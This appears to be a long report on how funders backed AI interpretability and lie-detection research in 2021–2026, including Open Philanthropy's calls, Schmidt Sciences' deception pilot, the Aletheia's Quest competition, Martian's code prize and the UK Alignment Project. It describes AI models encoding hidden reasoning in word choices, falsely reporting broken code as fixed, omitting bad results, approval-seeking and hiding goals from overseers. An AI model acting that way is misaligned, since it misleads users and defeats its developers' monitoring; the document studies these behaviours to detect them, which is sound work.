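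An SAE is limited because it treats each feature as a single direction with a strength, and some features may not have this form. For example, a language model might arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. The circle needs two directions, and neither means much without the other. Open Philanthropy considered the evidence for such features weak in language models but strong in some other types of network, and suggested looking for features that SAEs miss because they aren't single directions.

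Another limitation comes from the sparsity penalty, λ Σ|fᵢ|. Every active entry adds to the penalty, so an SAE does well with rare features such as car tyres but may struggle with features that apply to every word, such as the word's position in the text. The penalty may also encourage an SAE to split a general feature into many specific ones. Researchers could look for ways to merge these. They could also study the weights directly, since it may be impossible to find the true features by examining one layer's activity at a time.

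A more powerful tool can also find things that are not there. A flexible probe may learn to calculate a property for itself from the model's activity, even if the model never represents that property. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and compare:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

If the probe does almost as well on random labels, its success on the real labels is little evidence about the model. Open Philanthropy also suggested running the probe on a suitably randomised model and testing whether the supposed feature could be used to steer the original model.

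### Toy models and benchmarks

The 2021 ambition to reverse engineer a whole network survived in the part of the guide on toy models, which are very small networks built to show one aspect of a large one. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to fully reverse engineer more of them. Its model of success was work by Nanda and colleagues on a network that learned to add numbers on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 makes 2. The network converts each number into an angle and combines the angles with the school formula

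cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Researchers knew the algorithm that one network used for clock arithmetic, so they could test interpretability methods on that network. But a method might work only for clock arithmetic, so Open Philanthropy asked for a wider range of examples, including small networks that update probabilities as evidence arrives.

Open Philanthropy was also interested in whether a better understanding of a network leads to shorter proofs about it. The network in this experiment added numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so there were 12,769 possible sums. A researcher can prove that the network adds correctly by checking every sum, without understanding how it works. Someone who knows the algorithm may be able to prove it in fewer steps. If this holds for other networks, the length of the proof would be a way to measure how much a researcher understands, and a persuasive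 explanation that did not shorten the proof would count for little.

The section on benchmarks, like Casper's contests, addressed how to tell whether an explanation is right. One option is to build networks that run a known algorithm and ask researchers to recover it. Open Philanthropy criticized an existing benchmark because each step of the algorithm occupied its own component of the network. In real networks, one component may do several jobs, and a method could score well on this benchmark without being able to separate them. The guide suggested training networks to run many algorithms at once and letting training determine more of how the algorithms are arranged.

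### Making models easier to read

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. These steps are much easier to read than the model's weights. However, a model also computes a good deal in each forward pass, a single run through its layers that produces the next token, and none of this has to appear in the text.

In the area called "externalizing reasoning", Open Philanthropy wanted language models to do more of their reasoning in text. Applicants would train a model to be very weak in a single forward pass but much stronger with a long chain of thought, and they would have to widen that gap further than companies already had commercial reasons to.

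One suggested method starts with ordinary training text. A large model finds the tokens that are hard to predict and writes an explanation before each one, until every token is easy to predict from the text before it. A very small model then learns from the expanded text. Its small size should leave it less capacity for hidden planning.

Making a model depend on its chain of thought would not help if the visible text had a hidden meaning. For instance, a model might record part of a calculation by choosing between "Sure" and "Alright". Open Philanthropy starred research on such encoded reasoning, which it listed in the cluster on sophisticated misbehaviour. A chain of thought is useful for safety only if the model depends on it and people can understand it. Research on making models depend on their chain of thought addressed the first requirement, and research on encoded reasoning addressed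 the second.

Open Philanthropy was more doubtful about designing new architectures that are easier to interpret. It thought the subject had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", admitted that its staff might not be able to pick out the useful proposals, and steered undecided applicants towards other topics. Applicants had to eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small public model with about 70 million parameters, and show that it was easier to interpret than existing ones. Describing a component in words was not enough, since one can also describe matrix multiplication in words. Unlike Olah in 2021, Open Philanthropy did not insist that such a design perform as well as an ordinary network.

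### From understanding to usefulness

The comparison below applies the published requirements of the 2021 and 2025 calls to the same projects to show what changed. The verdicts are not Open Philanthropy's decisions.

| Project | 2021 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the floppy-ear neurons in an image classifier | Good fit | Poor fit, unless the findings carry over to language models |
| Train a probe to detect lies | Poor fit, since it yields no algorithm | Good fit, with a strong baseline |
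| Reduce bias by steering an SAE feature | Doubtful, since a feature is only part of an algorithm | Good fit, with prompting and fine-tuning as baselines |
| Fully explain a small network that updates probabilities | Doubtful, since Olah wanted standard networks | Good fit, if the network teaches something new |

In Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, the most favoured interpretability projects had to perform a practical task, and applicants had to check whether a simpler method performed it better. In 2021, a complete and correct explanation had counted as a success even if nobody could use it yet.

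The best reason for the new condition is that interpretability researchers had often judged their own work by whether an explanation looked convincing. Casper's complaint about the shortage of useful tools and the misleading circuits from Belilovsky's group were reasons to distrust that standard. Comparing a method with a baseline can show that it falls short, even when its explanations look convincing. Open Philanthropy also thought that AI systems might be able to do most knowledge work within a few years, which left less time for research whose uses might appear much later.

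Olah's argument for understanding still applies, though. A researcher can compare steering with prompting only after choosing a problem to measure, but he was concerned about problems nobody had thought of. Prompting and fine-tuning may also look strongest on models that have no reason to resist them. If a future model hides its goals, a good prompt may only make it better at hiding them. A white-box method that performs worse today could then be the only one that works, and funders who had dropped it in 2025 would have to start again.

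Open Philanthropy warned that many current safety techniques depend on an AI being unable to outwit people, and it wanted fundamental research into methods that could still work on much more capable systems. It applied the strong-baseline condition to white-box applications and activation monitoring but not to toy models, where it asked only that a project teach something about language models or how networks work. This division was sensible because a monitor that a company would install next year should beat the alternatives, while a theory of features has no obvious prompting baseline to compare against. The call's starred areas still gave applicants who could do either kind of work a reason to choose the more useful kind.

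### Spending after the call

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the number of applicants or a list of winners for the 2025 call, so it is hard to tell how much of the $40 million went to interpretability or whether the baseline condition changed what researchers did.

The technical AI safety team's overall spending is better documented. The team made about $40 million of grants in 2024, and late in 2025 it expected to make over $140 million that year. MATS, a programme that trains people for careers in AI safety, advertised a fellowship with the team in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which gives the 2025 total as more than $150 million. If the team spent the planned amount on the call, the call made up a little over a quarter of its grants that year.

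Totals for wider categories are larger:

| Category | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team | $40 million | Over $150 million | Not published |
| Technical safety, security and training combined | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| All AI safety grants, outside estimate | Not estimated | About $400 million | About $1 billion expected |

The second row comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which also reports $352 million committed in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. "Training" here means what the funder calls fieldbuilding, which is bringing people into the field and supporting them. The last row comes from *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, which counted 226 public grants in 2025. It had no figures for the value of any non-public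 grants, so the true total may be higher. It estimates that the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed $60 million that year.

Little of the money in the largest new grants was for interpretability alone. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a non-profit best known for its work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are working against their developers. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts the grant at $36 million. The funder's own figure is more reliable, and the lower one may be the amount for a single year. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, received a $68 million renewal over three years. Coefficient Giving also approved an initial $10 million, 12 days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, for him to set up an institute that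 would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a non-profit that launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the week of 10 July. Resolution's founding team came from both Timaeus and the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist. People sometimes describe the grant as one to Timaeus because Manifund cites it as a success for that group, but how much of the money supports research that Timaeus began is not public.

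According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the commitment is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Neither party's account connects the grant to the 2025 call, and $160 million is 32 times the top of the range Open Philanthropy advertised in it.

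Resolution aims to find principled reasons to expect that an AI which behaves well in training will also behave well elsewhere. In its launch announcement, it argued that most methods at AI companies are reactive and give little insight into when they will fail. Resolution plans to work on several theories at once and use AI systems to automate much of the research. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

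Some of this overlaps with interpretability. Timaeus had worked on singular learning theory, which studies why training leads a network to one solution and not to another that fits the data about as well. Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour, and the theory predicts that learning favours solutions with a low value of

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. This λ has nothing to do with the one in an SAE. Take a crude solution with L = 0.12 and λ = 10, and a more accurate one with L = 0.10 and λ = 20. With 1,000 examples, F is about 189 for the crude solution and 238 for the accurate one, so the crude one wins. With 10,000 examples the values are about 1,292 and 1,184, and the accurate one wins. This may help to explain why new structures can form inside a network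 quite suddenly. The formula describes an idealised form of learning, though, and researchers have to test how well it applies to ordinary training.

Resolution also plans research on game theory, on AI systems that help people check other AI systems, and on estimating rare failures, so counting the whole $160 million as interpretability funding is misleading. The grant is better evidence that Coefficient Giving was willing to make a very large bet on theoretical research, including interpretability.

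### Too few grantmakers, or the wrong ones

Some alignment researchers complain that Coefficient Giving neglects the hard parts of the problem because most of its grantmakers lack detailed technical models of them. After several discussions with staff, one critic thought that grantmakers rarely have frank exchanges about research priorities because most people who talk to them want money for a particular project. The critic also thought that people with the relevant knowledge are often bad at explaining it to someone who favours experiments on today's models. The critic did not see the institution itself as the obstacle, and thought that a single grantmaker who understood these arguments deeply could change a good deal.

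Staff answered that they had too few people. If they were not funding something worthwhile, they said, it was probably because nobody had the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, the organization usually ends up with one fewer grantmaker, and the money often waits another year.

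This answer concedes part of the complaint. Open Philanthropy had said in the 2025 call that its topics were biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and it marked transparent architectures with a dagger partly because it lacked expertise in them. Hiring more people with the same background would speed up grants but do little to correct this bias. On the other hand, the Resolution grant is hard to reconcile with the claim that Coefficient Giving funds only experiments on current models. Resolution has since added researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how agents reason and pursue goals, which it announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Many of the funder's critics consider that subject important, so some of the money may indirectly reach work they prefer.

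The claim of a staff shortage also met some scepticism. One commenter named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions of dollars with temporary grantmakers. Coefficient Giving replied that some organisations want other donors so they can stay independent, some could spend more but not well enough to meet its standard, and others were waiting for someone to investigate them. Only the last group supports the claim, because the others would remain underfunded even with a larger staff.

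### Calls for founders

Coefficient Giving does not seem to have opened a second broad call for technical safety research by early October 2026. It had calls with deadlines that year for AI governance and biosecurity, and another on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning that closed in February, but none was about interpretability. The MATS advertisement lists helping to write future calls as possible work for fellows, so more calls may follow.

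Coefficient Giving has put more effort into finding people to start organisations. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that the organisation received no promising applications for most of the activities it would like to fund. Its staff now also identify a gap, look for a founder and help that person begin, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.

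Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. According to Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*, the funder also employs talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals. Promising candidates submit their track record and their vision for an organisation, and the strongest may go directly to a short pitch meeting. In 2025, a researcher who wanted to compare SAE steering with a good prompt could have described the project in 300 words, but would need a plan for an organisation to apply to Tailwind.

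## Schmidt Sciences, Martian and the UK Alignment Project, 2025 and 2026

While Coefficient Giving looked for founders, other funders continued to invite proposals for individual research projects. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, ran two calls with deadlines in May 2026, one of which was only for interpretability. Martian, a company, offered $1 million for interpretability research on models that write code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) led the Alignment Project, a much broader programme that made 60 awards.

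### The Schmidt pilot on deception

Schmidt Sciences described its interpretability programme as a pilot. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, for one to three years, to researchers at universities and non-profits in any country. Overhead could not exceed 10%, and applicants could ask for time on Schmidt Sciences' own computers instead of money for computing. If the pilot showed signs of meaningful progress, Schmidt Sciences might invest much more.

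Schmidt Sciences wanted methods for detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and for steering models away from it. It defined a model's behaviour as deceptive when what the model says or does contradicts what it internally represents as true or as the best action. This is close to the weaker of Olah's two definitions of deception, but Schmidt Sciences added a long list of examples that goes well beyond false statements, including leaving out something the model knows the user needs, overstating its confidence and agreeing with a user to please them.

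Like Open Philanthropy in 2025, Schmidt Sciences wanted interpretability tools compared with simpler methods, but it expected the tools to beat methods that had no access to the model's weights. For steering, the methods to beat were prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. Schmidt Sciences was also interested in negative results showing where black-box fine-tuning consistently beats steering.

Schmidt Sciences kept the scope narrow. It excluded better training objectives for SAEs unless the researcher tested their effect on monitoring or steering, and general-purpose auditing techniques unless the researcher assessed what they did for deception. In 2021 Olah had wanted interpretability mainly for audits that could reveal problems nobody had anticipated, whereas Schmidt Sciences picked one problem in advance. Deception is a reasonable choice, since behavioural tests are especially bad at finding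 it, and a single target makes methods easier to compare. But even a perfect lie detector would miss the classifier that rejects white dogs, because its error involves no deception.

Schmidt Sciences planned to tell applicants its decisions in summer 2026, but no winners of either of its 2026 calls appear to be public. In late November, the news on its front page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*, included 28 new fellows in another AI programme and $10 million for research on AI and the humanities, but no awards from these calls. It may have made grants without announcing them there. The programme's most visible product so far is a competition.

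### A competition with hidden lies

Schmidt Sciences ran the Aletheia's Quest competition with Cadenza Labs, which studies lie detection, and NDIF, the platform at Northeastern for examining large models. Peter Hase, one of the organisers, had earlier challenged the link between finding a fact in a model and editing it. The organisers wanted to know which methods best detect lies, and how much white-box access adds to black-box methods.

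"Red teams" built datasets of lies and "blue teams" built detectors. According to Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, the organisers offered each selected red team $10,000 and up to $2,000 of computing, plus $15,000 for a dataset that met an agreed specification. Nine teams built datasets, according to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), so paying them all in full would have cost $243,000. The blue teams' prize pool was $50,000. This was probably a good way to divide the money, because lie detectors are easy to invent, but testing one fairly requires lies that its inventor has never seen.

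Under the competition's rules, a model lies if it states something it believes to be false. The organisers defined its belief as whatever it says consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. For example, a model would be lying if it saw its tests fail and then reported, "I fixed the code, it runs now". The models had to produce the lies themselves, but red teams could provoke lies with instructions, role-play or pressure, or fine-tune a model until it lied of its own accord.

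Blue teams could practise on Liars' Bench, an existing collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers. The organisers kept the new datasets private, ran each team's code on them and ranked the detectors by average AUROC, a measure of how well scores separate two groups:

AUROC = P(a lie scores higher than an honest answer) + ½ P(they score the same)

Suppose a detector scores three lies at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest answers at 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a lie with an honest answer, and the lie scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5. A result below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score honest answers higher than lies.

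Keeping the lies hidden matters because a detector can succeed on a familiar dataset for the wrong reason. In one part of Liars' Bench, models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found that 125 of the 139 lies Meta's Llama told there were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. A detector that only checked whether the reply denied knowledge would score 0.916 without looking inside the model, but it would miss other kinds of lie. A blue team that has never seen the test data cannot build such a shortcut into its detector, even by accident. Schmidt Sciences gave this reason for the design in *AI Interpretability*, saying it wanted teams to reveal deceptive behaviour "not known about in advance".

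Hidden data also helps avoid rewarding a detector that scored well by luck. EleutherAI (2026), a non-profit research group that entered the competition, built around 290 detectors in about a month. If 290 detectors are equally good and chance moves each measured score by about 0.01, the highest scorer will look about 0.03 better than it is. During the competition, teams could submit to a public leaderboard every half hour and adjust their methods to its scores, but they could not do this with the final test.

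### How much white-box access added

The competition had two tracks. In the black-box track, a detector could use the conversation and query both the suspect model and a smaller "trusted" model. In the white-box track, it could also use the suspect model's internal activity and next-word probabilities.

EleutherAI led both leaderboards for most of the month. In its black-box method, the trusted model first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrites the suspect's reply as a list of factual claims. Finally, it judges twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the two options swapped the second time to cancel any preference for the one listed first. The white-box version mainly adds a step that shows the suspect model its own conversation, asks whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and measures how strongly the model favours "no" over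 "yes".

The leaderboard used two datasets, Iris and Notus. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three families of models, calculated from EleutherAI's results.

| Method | Access | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' language model judge | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Organisers' best probe | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| EleutherAI's judge | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI's combined method | White-box | 0.987 | 0.903 |

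White-box access improved EleutherAI's results by only about 0.02. Interpretability contributed less than that, because the main addition was the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" when judging its own conversation. Those probabilities are a kind of output, and reading them requires no understanding of the network. EleutherAI used a probe only when a conversation involved tools and contained no factual claims to check. After the competition, it tested five probes on a wider set of lies, and each ranked honest answers above lies on at least one dataset.

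In its call, Schmidt Sciences described supervised probing as currently the best way to detect deceptive behaviour. The leaderboard is evidence against this, but probes did better on the hidden data. Al Zami and colleagues later tested several detectors on eight of the ten hidden datasets. A standard probe, trained on statements a model made when instructed to be honest or dishonest, averaged 0.784. That would have put it fifth among the 30 published entries, ahead of most of the teams' more elaborate methods.

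Al Zami and colleagues also tried a detector built from role-play. They had a model answer questions as a series of honest and deceptive characters, averaged its internal activity for each group and used the difference between the averages to score new answers. With the models' written reasoning included, the detector averaged 0.799 and would have come third, so at most two entries scored above 0.80 on these datasets. EleutherAI had reached 0.945 on the leaderboard and SAIN Groningen about 0.97, so the hidden lies were much harder to detect than the leading scores suggested.

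The winners' names do not appear to be public. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the method that won the white-box track scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript, as EleutherAI's method did. This approach is useful for monitoring, but it gives little support to the idea that researchers can catch lies by explaining a network's computation. It also depends on the model judging its transcript honestly, which a model trying to deceive its developers might not do.

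### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

White-box methods should have their clearest advantage when a lie and an honest answer are worded identically. If a model replies "I don't know", a reader can't tell from the words alone whether it knows the answer.

EleutherAI tested this with 120 trivia questions. The suspect model had answered half of them correctly in all five attempts and the other half wrongly every time. EleutherAI then attached the same denial to every question. Three judges given only the conversations still scored between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have relied on their own knowledge, which was a useful guide because language models train on much of the same text and tend to learn the same facts. A small judge's ability to answer a question predicted the right label with an AUROC of about 0.82.

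Al Zami and colleagues tried a white-box method on a similar problem. They used an AI assistant, Claude Opus, to write 60 questions that the model under test could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They then put the same denial after each. They averaged the model's internal activity over each group and took the difference:

v = mean activity (answer known) − mean activity (answer unknowable)

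Each new reply in which a model denies knowing an answer gets the score a · v/‖v‖, where a is the model's internal activity during that reply. A high score suggests that the denial is false. On identical denials by Llama, the method scored 0.793. Only 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The method also worked on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, though that test included only 34 lies.

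The two experiments used different questions, so their scores do not show which method is better. But EleutherAI's result is a reason to be cautious about Al Zami and colleagues' score. They acknowledge that the lies and the honest denials in their test answered different questions. A judge that saw only those questions might also have done well, and without that comparison it's hard to tell how much the model's internals contributed.

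### Problems with the competition

EleutherAI enjoyed the competition but had several complaints. It found Iris too easy, since the organisers' own judge had nearly solved it before anyone else entered. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted something, only three of them in the first week. Teams had little reason to talk to one another, and EleutherAI learned more from a short exchange with SAIN afterwards than from the previous two weeks of work.

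It also objected to the definition of a lie, which doesn't require any intention to mislead. In one example from Liars' Bench, a model correctly says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now answer deceptively, and then says the city is in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as a lie, even though it would fool nobody. A model that completes a long task and leaves its worst result out of the summary, however, may never state anything false. Schmidt Sciences' call treated such omissions as deception, but the competition could not test for them, so a winning detector could still miss much of what the call covered.

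### Interpretability in the Trustworthy AI call

The second call, on the "science of trustworthy AI", offered larger grants, with applications due on 17 May 2026. Schmidt Sciences would consider projects of up to $1 million and of $1 million to $5 million or more, and was most interested in the larger ones. It preferred collaborations between several laboratories. For the larger grants, it gave priority to projects that were clearly a main focus for the lead investigator, which discourages professors who already have many grants from adding another.

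Schmidt Sciences organised the research agenda around three aims: to explain and predict misalignment, to develop tests and remedies that still work in new situations, and to oversee systems more capable than people. It included interpretability as a possible way to answer certain questions, mostly about how models represent beliefs and goals and how those representations form during training, rather than as an aim in itself. The agenda also covers mesa-optimization, which Olah had raised in 2021, and the question of when changing a model's features or circuits works better than ordinary training of its behaviour.

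Another question concerns proxies, which are goals that coincide with the intended one during training but differ from it later. A model trained on users' ratings might learn to seek approval instead of being helpful. If users approve of every helpful answer in the training data, researchers cannot tell from the model's behaviour there which goal it has learned. They could look inside the network, or they could test the model in invented situations where a helpful answer would annoy the user. The agenda allows both approaches, so interpretability researchers had to compete with people who proposed simpler experiments.

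Schmidt Sciences also published common reasons for rejection. Some applicants had no central question, promised only to "explore" a topic, or did not explain what anyone would learn if the project failed. Others offered a benchmark without a good argument that it measured what they claimed. Open Philanthropy had criticised an interpretability benchmark for much the same reason in 2025.

The programme had made awards before. In June 2026, Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* listed more than 50 people under it, including Yoshua Bengio, and nobody under the interpretability programme, which had not yet made its decisions. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) describes one earlier grant. Aylin Caliskan received $300,000 to study when and why language models show motivated reasoning, as people do when they argue for a conclusion they already favour. She hopes to make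 models' reasoning more transparent, but a researcher could do much of this work from a model's answers alone.

Roger Grosse and Surya Ganguli, two of the five interpretability grantees that Open Philanthropy listed in March 2024, were also on the page under other Schmidt programmes, Grosse as an AI2050 fellow and Ganguli as a Schmidt Science Polymath. Several funders evidently wanted to support some of the same academics, which makes it harder to credit any one funder with a change in what those academics study.

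### Martian's four complaints

Martian builds interpretability tools and works on the problems its prize covers, so it would benefit from better methods, whoever invented them, and from a general belief that interpretability matters. It nevertheless set out the criticisms a sceptic could reasonably make of the field, and Casper, Nanda and Belinkov were among the researchers who commented on the text. This makes the criticism more credible, although a list of unsolved problems is also good advertising for a company that hopes to solve them.

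The first complaint is that findings do not generalise. Martian argues that many explanations fit the examples a researcher happened to use without identifying the algorithm the model runs. The probes that reversed on unfamiliar lies are good evidence for this. However, the complaint combines two faults, failing on new inputs to the same model and failing to carry over to other models. Suppose the student's floppy-ear circuit passes all her tests in InceptionV1, but no other classifier contains it. Her explanation of InceptionV1 is still correct, though less useful than she hoped. It would be wrong if it failed on new photographs in InceptionV1. The field has had some success with the milder problem of carrying findings over to other models, since the curve detectors in *Zoom In* appeared in four networks.

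Martian's second complaint is that interpretability is useless, meaning that engineers rely on few of its tools. It cites a Google DeepMind finding that SAEs did worse than a linear probe at a safety-related classification task, after which DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority. But a probe also reads the model's internal activity, so the finding is evidence against SAEs and modest evidence for another white-box method. EleutherAI's black-box judge supports the complaint more strongly, because it nearly matched a method with full access. Still, "useless" goes too far, since the entrants who found all four secret trojans in the MIT contest used white-box tools.

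Third, Martian calls the field's successes incomplete. The well-known GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects explains how the model handles sentences written to a template, but not how it works out whom a pronoun refers to in ordinary text. Different SAEs also divide the same activity into different features. These criticisms are true, but how much they matter depends on the task. An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden goal needs to understand nearly everything that could contain one, while a monitor that catches half of a model's lies is already useful.

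The last complaint is that the methods do not scale. Detailed circuit analysis takes enormous human effort even on small models, and some developers have trained SAEs with tens of millions of features that still cover only part of one model. Less demanding methods have scaled better. Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with 52 billion parameters, and Al Zami and colleagues scored the answers of a 70-billion-parameter model with a single dot product.

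Martian's more original point is that, for models that reason at length before they answer, understanding each forward pass perfectly might not explain how the system reached its conclusion. Most interpretability methods examine one pass, but these models spread their work over thousands of passes and sometimes over many attempts. One result from the lie-detection data supports this. When Al Zami and colleagues included the models' written reasoning, the average of their main detector rose from 0.657 to 0.758, evidently because some of the evidence of lying was in the reasoning and not in the reply.

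### Why Martian chose code

Martian wanted researchers to study models that write programs. Researchers can run a program, inspect each step and check whether the result is correct, so it should be easier to ask precise questions about what the model is doing. Code models also plan, use tools and edit large collections of files, which makes them more realistic subjects than the toy networks that many researchers study. Martian also sees mechanistic interpretability as the reverse of programming, because it turns a network's behaviour back into a description of a program instead of turning a desired behaviour into code.

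The argument from testing is weaker than it looks, because an exact check on a model's output doesn't make a researcher's explanation of the network any easier to verify. Suppose a model writes a program that sorts a list by repeatedly picking out the smallest number. A researcher can confirm that the program works and follow every step as it runs. But the program runs after the model has finished writing it, so those steps don't show how the model produced it. The model may have reproduced the program from its training data without doing anything like sorting.

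Code is more helpful for testing the effects of changing the network. A researcher might believe that a certain feature makes the model omit checks for invalid input. She could turn the feature down, have the model write 1,000 programs and count how many now contain the check. She could also count the programs that worked before the change and now fail. Martian specifically wanted this second measurement, known as a regression test, because no company will adopt a fix that breaks its product. Studies of bias or honesty rarely have such a clear measure of the damage a change causes. The advantage shrinks on the larger tasks that Martian preferred, since a code change across many files can pass every test and still contain a fault.

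Martian also had a commercial reason to choose code, which it called the largest industrial use of language models. Its potential customers would value a method that makes code models safer or more predictable. The research is still useful for safety. When a model outputs "it runs now" after receiving failed test results, anyone can show that the statement is false by running the code, so such cases would make good test data for a lie detector.

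Martian planned to award money to papers according to how much progress they could make on the four problems. It wanted interpretability methods compared with simple alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, not only with one another. But it also invited mathematical definitions of a correct explanation, and ways for regulators to verify that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism without seeing a company's secrets. No single score could rank such different papers, so the outcome depends much more on the judges' taste than it did in Aletheia's Quest.

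### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New partners had brought the total to £27 million by the time it announced its first grants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, and the other partners include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and public bodies in Canada and Australia. AI companies were helping to fund research that outsiders might use to judge their products, although a government institute ran the programme.

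AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, the strength of the team and whether anyone could act on the results. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their budgets, plans and explanations of how the work would reduce risk. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 of the 101 won funding. Overall, about one application in 13 succeeded, compared with one in eight for FLI's call in 2015.

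Split equally, the whole £27 million would come to £450,000 per project. The first grantees probably received less on average, because AISI planned to open another round in summer 2026.

The programme gave interpretability no special priority. When AISI announced the awards, it mentioned mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but gave no count by subject. Counting the interpretability grants would require classifying the 60 projects one by one, and some would be hard to classify, as the three that AISI described in detail show.

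The closest is Scientist AI, which is being developed by LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Open Philanthropy showed a similar interest in 2025 in models that reason in text. LawZero is trying to build a system that is easier to inspect, whereas most interpretability researchers study networks that are already trained. If the two parts learned to give words private meanings, researchers would still have to examine their internals.

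Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, received a grant to study rules and incentives for AI systems. Their plan, which does not require examining a network's weights, is to model how a system adapts to its users over time and what happens when developers deliberately make it forget things.

The third project belongs to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. Training can lead a network to many different solutions, and it is hard to predict which one today's methods will produce. Silverstein and a colleague developed a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so that researchers could predict which kinds of solution are likely. She and Ganguli will test it on larger models and try to steer training towards more complex, aligned solutions when simpler, misaligned ones also fit the data. Ganguli's earlier grant from Open Philanthropy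 was for interpretability, but this project is about which network results from training, and it could succeed without anyone learning what that network's features mean.

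## How the calls reached academics outside the safety community

The Alignment Project paid economists to work on AI safety. A funder can do this only if economists hear about the money and their universities accept the funder's terms.

To take a hypothetical example, a professor teaches computational linguistics at a mid-sized American state university and uses probes to study how language models represent grammar. She has never worked on safety and does not read the forums where safety researchers talk.

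### Forums, mailing lists and research offices

An academic outside the safety community would probably have missed Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. Open Philanthropy showed a draft to readers of the Alignment Forum two months before it opened the call, and later also posted the finished texts there. Anyone could apply, but forum readers had more time to plan a project and could comment on the terms.

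Open Philanthropy announced its 2025 call on a similar site, the Effective Altruism Forum, but people also heard about it in other ways. Narayanan (2025) forwarded the call to a computing mailing list at Auburn University in Alabama on 10 March, five weeks before the deadline. The email gave the budget, the deadline and the length of the first application, and included Open Philanthropy's encouragement to people who had "barely thought about" the research topics. It did not describe the topics or the risks of advanced AI, so Auburn's professors had to follow a link to learn the reasons for the funding.

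University offices also passed on the two Schmidt Sciences calls of 2026. The Office of Foundation Relations at the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC) emailed science faculty about the interpretability call nine weeks before the deadline. UCSC's *Open call* (2026) advertised two webinars and offered help with proposals. Applicants had to file an intake form before the university's internal deadlines. Tel Aviv University's research authority set its deadline a week before Schmidt Sciences' own. It listed the call for the humanities and social sciences as well as engineering and the exact sciences, so philosophers who study lying may have seen it. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* announced the other, larger call to scientists there.

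The effective altruists' own opportunities board listed the interpretability call as *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, with labels such as "Direct high impact on an important cause" and "Skill-building & building career capital". The notice at Santa Cruz omitted these labels but gave the limit on overhead, which a professor's department would want to know.

These four university listings are evidence that the calls reached people outside the safety community, but not that those people applied. Adding "humanities" to a listing takes a research office little effort. The funders do not seem to have published figures on how applicants heard about their calls, and this kind of publicity depends on someone at each university passing the news on.

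The best measure of reach comes from UK AISI, which received about 800 applications for the Alignment Project from 466 institutions in 42 countries. That is an average of fewer than two per institution, so the applications cannot have come mainly from a handful of safety centres. However, many of the applicants may already have been working on alignment, which a count of institutions does not show.

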